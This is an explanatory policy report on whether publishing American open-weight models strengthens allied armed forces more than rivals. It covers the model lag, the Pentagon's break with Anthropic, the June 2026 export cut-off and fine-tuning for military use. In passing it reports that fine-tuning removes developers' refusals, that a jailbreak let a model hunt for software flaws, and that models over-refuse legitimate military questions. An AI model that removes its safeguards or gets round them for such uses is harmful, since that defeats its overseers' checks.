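# Do American open-weight AI models strengthen allied militaries more than they arm rivals?

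## What are open-weight models, and what is claimed about their military effect?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and change it. Meta popularised the practice for large language models, which generate text and computer code, when it released Llama in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to it with its R1 model in January 2025, and by 2026 American and Chinese companies were publishing such models every few months. Armed forces can download them too. An American release is therefore available on the same day to US allies (states with an American defence commitment or a close partnership), third countries aligned with neither Washington nor Beijing, and the rivals whose forces the United States plans against, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

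Nobody in the debate disputes that. Some conclude that the United States should publish strong models anyway, because allies and third countries will otherwise build on Chinese ones. Others answer that releasing a model near the frontier (the most capable models at the time) gives rival forces whatever it gives friendly ones.

### Weights and what their holder can do with them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. The model converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many steps of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Much of what the model has learned is stored in the weights, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the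 race* explains. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, but running the model takes a rack of specialised chips.

Inference is running a finished model to get answers. It does not change the weights, but every answer uses some computing power, so a force that downloads a model for free still pays for chips and electricity. Fine-tuning is training a finished model further on one's own data for a particular task, as an air force might do with its maintenance records. It changes the weights, needs far less computing power than the original training, and can remove the refusals that a developer built in. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. It does not require the other model's weights, so a company can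 distil a rival's model by sending it a large number of questions through the ordinary paid service.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers get hosted access, which means that they send questions to a provider's servers and get answers back. The provider can watch the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. In a 2024 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked groups that were using OpenAI's models for cyber operations. According to the comment, which is quoted in NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, this would have been impossible if the groups had run the models on their own hardware. NTIA also inferred from the episode that state-linked groups may use closed models even where open ones are available.

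Some developers also sell hosted access to their open-weight models, as Moonshot does with Kimi. A ministry that uses Kimi through Moonshot's servers depends on the company just as a user of a closed model depends on its provider. If the ministry downloads the weights and runs the model itself, it no longer depends on Moonshot's servers.

Open-weight models are also less open than open-source models, although politicians and generals often use the terms interchangeably. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that an open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the full data recipe. Someone who has such a model can run and alter it without knowing what went into it.

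### Why nobody can recall a release

After a developer publishes a model, it cannot delete the copies that others have made. Those copies run without contacting the developer, even on the air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection, that armed forces use for classified work. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, concludes in an explainer that a model once opened "cannot later be closed or effectively contained". Many releases carry a licence that restricts their use, but the developer cannot see how a foreign defence ministry uses the model, and a foreign army has little reason to fear being sued for breach of licence.

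Limiting a release by nationality also fails, because users' nationality is hard to verify even for hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Although it ran the servers and controlled every account, it could not separate Americans from foreigners, let alone allies from rivals. The developer of a publicly downloadable model has even less control, since anyone who obtains the file can pass it on.

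In this episode, the power that lets Washington deny a hosted model to China also let it withdraw the model from everyone else, including allies, without warning.

### The gap in December 2026

How much anyone gains from an open-weight model depends partly on how good the model is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this on 3 December using the Progress Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's score for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

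The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot's successor to K3, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

These figures change because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Over a longer period, the lag looks fairly stable. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Other measures give similar results. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from data on the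 length of tasks models can complete.

These indices cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true frontier is further ahead. None of the indices tests military work, but they do show that the strongest model any army could download at the end of 2026 was Chinese.

### What the AI Action Plan contains

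*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, sets out the official American case for open models. Its section on them is short, and most of the reasons it gives are civilian. Start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, academic researchers need the weights for rigorous experiments, and many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to a closed vendor. The strategic argument takes up three sentences. It says that America needs "leading open models founded on American values", that these could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and that "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". The plan leaves the decision to publish a model to its developer but says the government should create a supportive environment. Its five recommended actions cover computing power for start-ups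 and academics, research programmes, and adoption by small and medium-sized businesses, and none concerns defence.

The document discusses allies in other sections. According to the introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will reap "broad economic and military benefits", and the United States must "ensure our allies are building on American technology". In a later part on diplomacy and security, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House proposes to export the full American stack of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to all countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". It argues that failing to meet their demand would be "an unforced error", since they would turn to America's rivals.

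The same part of the plan also calls for "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". The White House has a mechanism that might do this for exports. Industry consortia propose packages, and the resulting deals must meet US-approved security requirements, so the government can choose who receives what. An open release involves no such choice, and the White House did not explain how its support for open models fits with its wish to stop free-riding. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried about China benefiting from shared American knowledge.

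The plan never connects open models with allied armed forces. Its chapter on military adoption deals with the US Department of Defense, and its provisions on allied defence industries aim to stop rivals from supplying or investing in them. The argument about allied militaries comes from other people.

### How the argument reached allied armies

In November 2024 Meta made Llama available to US agencies and contractors working on defence. Scale AI, one of the contractors, was fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, presented this as a contribution to the security of America "and of its closest allies too". He expected a worldwide standard for open models to emerge, as it had for the operating systems Linux and Android, and argued that it was in the democratic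 world's interest for that standard to be American rather than Chinese. The arrangements he announced were all with American agencies and firms, and he presented allied armies as beneficiaries of a general American lead.

Two retired US Army generals made the claim more directly. Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, wrote after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on military use, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Dees argued that the dispute showed that renting closed models gives a private firm a veto over military operations. He wanted Washington to invest in open models that the government "and its closest allies can control, audit, and deploy without external constraint". Marks (2026), in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI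 systems*, added that no commander would accept a single point of failure in a weapon system or a communications network. He asked the United States to fast-track open-weight models for itself and its allies.

Dees and Marks both make a reasonable case for holding the weights, but they offer less support for publishing them. Neither cites an allied force that has done better with an open model than with a closed one. Dees lists several ways to get what he wants, including models developed by the government or built specially for defence, and some of these would not require releasing anything to the public. He warns at length about rivals using DeepSeek but does not discuss what they would do with an American model. Marks comes closer to this problem when he says that frontier abilities, once they exist, are unlikely to stay within one company or country. If that is right, withholding a model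 does little more than delay their spread. Marks does not say how long the delay would last or how much it would help an army.

A broader version of the argument is about worldwide adoption rather than military use. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people everywhere will use the best model whatever its origin, so American open models would spread widely if they were at least as good as the best Chinese ones. On Raschka's scores, American open models were behind the best Chinese ones in December 2026.

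### The case against release

Opponents of open-weight models argue that rivals can download them too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from publishing weights. He considered it necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

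The more developed form of this objection concerns export controls. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. A developer that publishes the finished weights gives away the product of those chips, and the recipient only has to pay for adapting it. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts the cost of training a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars and the cost of fine-tuning one, including for military purposes, at as little as $200. The low figure relies on QLoRA, a technique that compresses the original weights, leaves them fixed and trains only a small set of added numbers. Adapting a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost much more, and the $200 covers only computation, not military data or the people who know how to use it. Running a model at scale also takes chips, which the controls still restrict. But by any estimate,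 training a model costs far more than adapting one, and CSET makes the same point without dollar figures.

The US government's NTIA (2024) warned that rivals could use American weights for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms, and that American developers would be unable to trace this use. It also expected open models to strengthen ties with partners such as South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland. It concluded that how much open models added to rivals' military research was unknown, and on 30 July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict the weights then available. The assessment rested partly on a premise that no longer holds, that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built abroad. That lead gave Chinese laboratories an obvious reason to start from Llama.

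### The letter and the reply of July 2026

The debate intensified again in the summer of 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, many firms, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the defence contractor Palantir, signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single provider, and they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders against cyberattack need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside eyes will find flaws that a closed developer would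 miss.

The letter is mainly about the American economy. It mentions the US military once, as a user of open-source software, and does not mention allies or China. Anyone citing it to support the claim that open releases strengthen allied armies would need to make the military argument separately.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He rejected the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the reverse, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence takes years to organise. He supports keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation,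 and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell the chips, servers and software used to run open ones.

Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build models more powerful than the American ones and use them to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. He ranks the misuse of open models second. He argues that the first danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open, and that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to the PLA, for drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

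If Amodei is right, the gravest military threat does not depend on anyone publishing model weights, and a ban on open weights would not prevent it. American releases could still contribute to the threat, because the builders of a secret Chinese model might start from American weights or train on the outputs of an American open model, where no provider could detect them. Amodei does not discuss this possibility, since the ban in question concerned American firms' use of Chinese models. How much it matters depends on how advanced China's own models already are.

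### Four factual questions

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a release with no model at all. A general who wants open models for allies imagines an ally with no model under its own control, while a congressman who wants to stop them imagines a Chinese army with no good model of its own. In both cases, the relevant measure is the marginal gain, which is what a force can do with the release beyond what it could have done with its best alternative. Claims about the military effect of American open models therefore depend on four questions that evidence can help answer.

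- What do allied forces gain from holding the weights themselves? Dees and Marks assert that control is worth a great deal. The answer depends on what these forces do with a model that hosted access would not allow.
- What would allies and third countries use otherwise? It could be a closed American model, a Chinese open one, a European one or none. The case for release is strongest where the real alternative is Chinese and where using a Chinese model does an army some harm.
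- What do rivals gain, given what they already have? A Chinese unit that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro may get little from Ergo, which scores lower. An American model ahead of every Chinese one would be a different matter.
- Who can exploit the same weights better? Turning a file into military power takes adoption capacity, which means money, computing power, data, skills and organisation. CSET suggests that the United States and its allies may have an edge, because much of the open-source software world is on their territory. The White House, on the other hand, described slow adoption inside large, established organisations as the main bottleneck in America itself, and asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing their own use of AI with that of rivals.

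## What does an allied force gain from holding the weights itself?

Supporters of open models say that a force with its own copy of the weights can run the model on an air-gapped network, train it on classified data, keep a tested version unchanged, change contractors without losing the model, and keep using it if a supplier or a foreign government withdraws access. These benefits give the force more control over the model but don't make the model more capable. A closed developer could grant much of that control by contract, so an ally's gain depends on the terms it could have got for a closed model.

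Much of the reasoning appears in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper by Masao Dahlgren for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It concerns the US Department of Defense, not allies, and treats AI developers as part of the defence industry, like shipbuilders. Dahlgren thought open models could give the Pentagon more suppliers, make AI systems easier to maintain, improve security and reliability, and serve specialised uses that commercial developers neglect. He called the evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to compare open and closed models on its own tasks. He also asked it to record where it used open models, how many newer contractors relied on them and how they affected costs.

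The Pentagon's later announcements do not include those figures. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the US Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense), reports more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. It does not separate open models from closed ones or mention savings. Most of the numbers on military performance come from companies that sell the models.

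### Running without a connection

A force that runs a model itself sends no data to an outside provider. Security rules usually forbid sending secret material to the provider of a hosted model, which may also keep a record of it. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

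An allied force also has reason to hold the weights itself because, in war, an enemy can destroy the data centre or the network that connects soldiers to it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) makes this point. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells military language models for laptops and other local hardware. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), officials from OpenAI, Scale AI and US European Command also described an interest in such models. Models for the front have to be small because storage and computing power are plentiful at the strategic level but scarce "down at the foxhole", according to a speaker in the US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

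According to CSIS, if a contractor runs an open model in an isolated system, the Pentagon may not need to certify the model's developer as well as the contractor. Outside researchers can examine published weights for flaws, although an enemy can study them too.

But closed models also run on classified networks. Until its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon allowed only one AI platform, Claude, on its classified network, according to Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). The military used Claude with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sifts satellite images and other intelligence, to suggest hundreds of targets in the war with Iran. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified network, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported.

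The developer may have little power over a closed model installed on a classified network. In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it and could not see what the military did with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It also said that it could not manipulate the deployed model, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it was contesting the government's claim that it was a supply chain risk. But if its account is right, a closed model on a classified network protects secrets and resists a sudden shutdown about as well as an open one.

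So at headquarters, at least, the need to work offline is a weak reason to publish weights. Even Patrick McSpadden, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer who favours open models, expects closed ones to remain necessary for some work involving sensitive intelligence sources, advanced weapons and strategic planning.

The argument is stronger for small devices in the field. TechSpot reports that the Pentagon's recent agreements let it deploy AI within its existing secure cloud systems, but a unit that has lost its connection cannot reach a classified cloud and needs a model on the device itself. A developer of closed models could license a small one for this, but it would have to accept that an enemy might capture the laptop and the weights with it. The developer of an open model doesn't face this risk because its weights are already public.

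### Training on military data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so whoever does it must have access to them. If the model is hosted, the provider does the fine-tuning, and the customer has to send it the training data. A force with its own copy can fine-tune the model inside a classified facility and keep the new weights there, which matters because they contain some of what the model learned from the secret data.

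According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir sells a system that lets government agencies run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on isolated networks, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) covered the launch in the trade press on 30 June 2026. NVIDIA does not name a military unit that has used the system in these ways.

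EdgeRunner AI has published more detailed results. The company took gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and trained it further on 1.6 million question-and-answer records. Other language models had generated these records from military documents and websites. The company then compared the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5, which was one of the best closed models at the time.

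The comparison used four sets of questions with answers based on official doctrine. One contained 5,000 questions on general military knowledge. The others had 180 on infantry and other combat arms, 446 on battlefield medicine and 142 on cyber operations. Both models answered each set at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which made twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three and GPT-5 in two. In the other seven, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

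That is an impressive result for a model small enough to run on local hardware, but it does not mean that the two models were equally good. On the cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5. The researchers counted this as a tie because the test was so short that the estimate was very uncertain. The gap in medicine was clearer, and a medic would have had good reason to prefer the closed model. Compared with GPT-5 at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B at the high setting made 52% more errors, while GPT-5 at the high setting made 10% fewer.

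The test also favoured EdgeRunner 20B, which had trained on military documents, whereas GPT-5 received no special instructions or preparation. Finding out what holding the weights adds would require comparing EdgeRunner 20B with a closed model that its developer had fine-tuned on the same documents, which FitzGerald and colleagues did not do. They keep the test questions secret for national security reasons, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

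Open models have also had shortcomings in military use. The gpt-oss models handle only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so they cannot interpret drone footage by themselves. Commercial developers also train their models to avoid talking about violence, terrorism and weapons. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones, and reported that current models refuse many legitimate military questions. Because EdgeRunner AI had the weights of gpt-oss-20b, it could alter a military version to answer far more of these questions, though performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

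A customer of a closed model cannot make that change itself, but it can ask the developer to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". A smaller ally could make the same request, but it would be a much less important customer.

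CSIS also thought that open models would help with military tasks too narrow to interest a large developer. Its best example in 2024 was document search. Embedding models turn passages of text into lists of numbers, so a computer can find passages with similar meanings even when the words differ. Open embedding models already led the performance rankings, and a headquarters could use them to search millions of classified documents. An ally may not need a model close to the frontier for this work.

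### Keeping a tested version and changing contractors

An armed force has to test a system before relying on it. If the provider of a hosted model later updates it, the test results may no longer apply. CSIS noted that the performance of some closed models had drifted over time. Published weights change only when their holder changes them, so a force can keep using the version it tested and investigate any failure on that same version. The force also has to decide when to replace that version, because a frozen model gradually falls behind newer ones. A closed model on an isolated network should also stay fixed if the contract lets the customer refuse updates.

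The argument about contractors is more specific to open models. AI systems need maintenance because the data, the equipment and the enemy's methods all change. If only the original developer can retrain the model, the customer has to pay whatever that developer charges. With open weights, the customer can invite other companies to bid for the work.

CSIS argued that a company needs an AI system's weights to maintain it, just as a mechanic needs an aircraft's technical data. The US Army has often struggled to service equipment because the manufacturer kept the technical data. For its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion, the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for an open, modular design. The winner offered full access to the data needed for maintenance.

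The comparison is a good argument for holding the weights, but not for publishing them. The aircraft manufacturer gave its data to the Army without publishing them, and a military customer could likewise demand the weights of a closed model. CSIS doubted that developers would agree, since they would have to let competitors modify their most valuable product. It still expected open models to help the government in negotiations by giving it an alternative to point to.

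A contractor can fine-tune an open model and keep the new version to itself, leaving the customer with only the freely available original. An ally that wants to change contractors later has to secure the rights to the fine-tuned weights from the start, as Palantir's customers are supposed to be able to do.

Supplier diversity, which CSIS raised, is the only benefit that depends on many people having the weights. Only a few companies can afford to train a large model, so Dahlgren worried that the Pentagon would have too few suppliers. Open models let small firms build military products without training their own. If a developer gave its weights privately to a defence ministry, the ministry would have to arrange access for each of these firms.

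### The Pentagon changes its supplier

In 2026, the Pentagon learned how hard it is to replace a closed model. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the government designated the company a supply chain risk in early March, the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks.

Estimates of the work involved varied. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cited a forecast of at least three months, because operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and check that the replacements worked as expected. In Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never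 again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily". A swap presumably takes minutes only if a replacement is already approved and installed, and in March the Pentagon had depended on a single vendor.

Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An open model would have removed the Pentagon's reason for moving, because Anthropic could not have set conditions on how the military used it. If the Pentagon had still wanted to switch to a different model, the move would have taken most of the same effort. The Pentagon also chose to leave Claude and kept using it for some tasks during the move, so it did not lose the model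 overnight.

In May it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its networks for secret and more highly classified work. They included NVIDIA and Reflection, a start-up that NVIDIA backs. Michael described open-source AI as "a new effort here at the department". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the announcement did not include when the models would be available or how much the companies would earn, and that some companies were still finalising details. Three weeks later Reflection had not yet published a frontier open-weight model, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The replacements that Michael praised in September, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, came from companies that had signed up to supply closed models.

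The Pentagon therefore responded to its dependence on one company mainly by using several. Allies could do the same to protect themselves from a dispute with any single developer, but they would still be exposed to the US government, which has authority over all of these companies.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order barred all foreign nationals from access, including those employed by Anthropic, and as the company described it, made no exception for allies. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

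In its letter, the government did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 look for weaknesses in software. The company said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. Whether or not that assessment was fair, the suspension was not a response to anything allies had done with the models, and they had no way to end it.

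Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly backed the government's decision. She listed international partners and allies among those whose security the department was prioritizing, although they had just lost access.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after almost three weeks, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that a small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates this partial return to 30 June and describes the group as approved US government organisations and participants in Anthropic's cyberdefence programme. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future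 models, and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Allied politicians reacted strongly. Fortune (2026) described renewed European calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under a country's own control, and Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reported similar alarm for South Korean readers. The privacy professionals' association IAPP quotes two former ministers. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were studying or trying out.

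Another IAPP article argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. On this view, officials wanted to address a safety problem and used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available, and Americans lost the models too. That seems a fair reading of the motive. But a defence ministry also has to plan for accidents and poorly designed orders, and in a crisis the models would have been just as unavailable to it whatever the motive.

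This is the strongest evidence that an ally's hosted access can fail, but it does not show how much military harm a failure would do. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only that week, so hardly anyone could have built an important system around it, and Anthropic's other models remained available. Carns's examples were civilian, and none of these reports names an allied unit that lost a working tool.

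An open model would have kept running throughout. It would also have been weaker than the models that disappeared, judging by the average lag of about four months. An ally with enough computing power may do best to use hosted models in peacetime, for the best performance, and keep an open model installed and tested as a reserve.

### Which forces have used American open models?

The clearest example of actual use is SOFChat, a platform that serves all of US Special Operations Command. It includes Llama, and the start-up Legion Intelligence helped to build it. Meta (2025) says that SOFChat lets special operations forces produce intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. The company does not explain how these speeds were measured or whether a closed model would have done as well. Meta also reports that Lockheed Martin's engineers used Llama to understand a government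 flight simulation system and write code compatible with it.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. Meta worked with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command on a pilot to speed up routine repairs. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs* announced research agreements with the Army and Air Force laboratories. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reported that on 18 August the company and the Army's AI integration centre announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model they had fine-tuned on Army data for use on isolated networks. The research agreements and the finished model may lead to something useful, but they don't show that soldiers rely on EdgeRunner's models.

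The evidence on allied forces is much thinner. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies, a step that *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* called a major change in the company's policy on military applications. Soon afterwards it extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, said that these governments could fine-tune Llama on their own security data, host it at different levels of classification and put specialised versions on devices in the field.

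The case that American open models strengthen allied armies still rests mainly on trials by US forces, and on the assumption that allied forces could repeat them. When Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, described what allies were now allowed to do, he listed more than a dozen companies that could help them, but his only example of a military project was American. Meta's separate account of Llama's military uses mentions foreign personnel once, where it says that Lockheed Martin's training and simulation work also supports "international pilots". Reflection has a partnership with South Korea to build a "sovereign AI cloud", but Axios does not describe it as a military project.

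Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel were not on Meta's list in September 2025, although all three have urgent military needs. Meta said it would consider more countries in consultation with the US government. Anyone can obtain the weights of Meta's model, but a ministry that respects the licence would have to wait for permission. OpenAI's gpt-oss models avoid this problem because their Apache 2.0 licence does not limit use to particular countries.

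An ally might instead negotiate for a closed model on its own classified network, as the Pentagon has done. If that copy worked the way Anthropic describes its Pentagon installation, it would have kept running in June, though the company might have had to stop updating and supporting it. Washington and a developer could also agree to share weights only with allies. Both arrangements would require the consent of an American company, and probably of the American government, before a crisis began. An ally needs neither to use a model published under a permissive licence, which matters most to governments with little bargaining power.

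But an ally does not need an American model for this. It can just as easily download the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of December 2026.

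## Would better American open models replace Chinese ones abroad?

The case for American open models depends on two assumptions, that allies and third countries are moving to Chinese models like Kimi and that they would choose American ones instead if those were good enough. Many software developers have adopted Chinese models. Governments have moved more slowly, and most of those that build on a foreign open model still use an American one. Nearly all the evidence is about civilian use, so armed forces' choices have to be inferred from it.

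### What the download figures measure

Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions, uses the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%.

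That is a narrow lead, and it covers image, video and speech models as well as language models. More than half of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of which adapt or repackage other developers' work. The result depends heavily on who gets credit for these copies. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covered the same study but printed a table with China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. Individuals had 13.9% in that table and 33.8% in the paper, probably because the table credited adapted models to the original developer. Longpre and colleagues consider both ways of counting valid.

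*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 models, all of them language models. By its count, total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models had 723 million. The report counted every request for a model file, so a program that fetches the same file each night adds a download each time, while an army that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand computers adds only one.

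Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (or weights), made up about three-quarters of the downloads because they are cheap to run and developers use them in automatic tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies combined.

Another common measure is the number of derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise adapting an existing one. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* pointed out that Hugging Face counted 151,448, which was still 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had. The count was growing by about 200 a day, according to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November it had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's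 *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's autumn report. Many of these derivatives probably have few users, because 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, which summarises the summer report.

These statistics show that Qwen has become a standard starting point for developers. But they sort models by the maker's country, not the downloader's, so they can't show whether developers in Jakarta or Warsaw have moved to Qwen faster than developers in California.

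### The Pentagon's figure for American use

In December 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Bloomberg that more than 60% of the AI tokens used in the United States go to open models from Chinese companies. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Michael warned that Americans would gradually come to depend on these models if they had no domestic alternative, according to *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案*, a Chinese news report on the interview from 中华网. He supported American open models as a cheaper option than closed ones.

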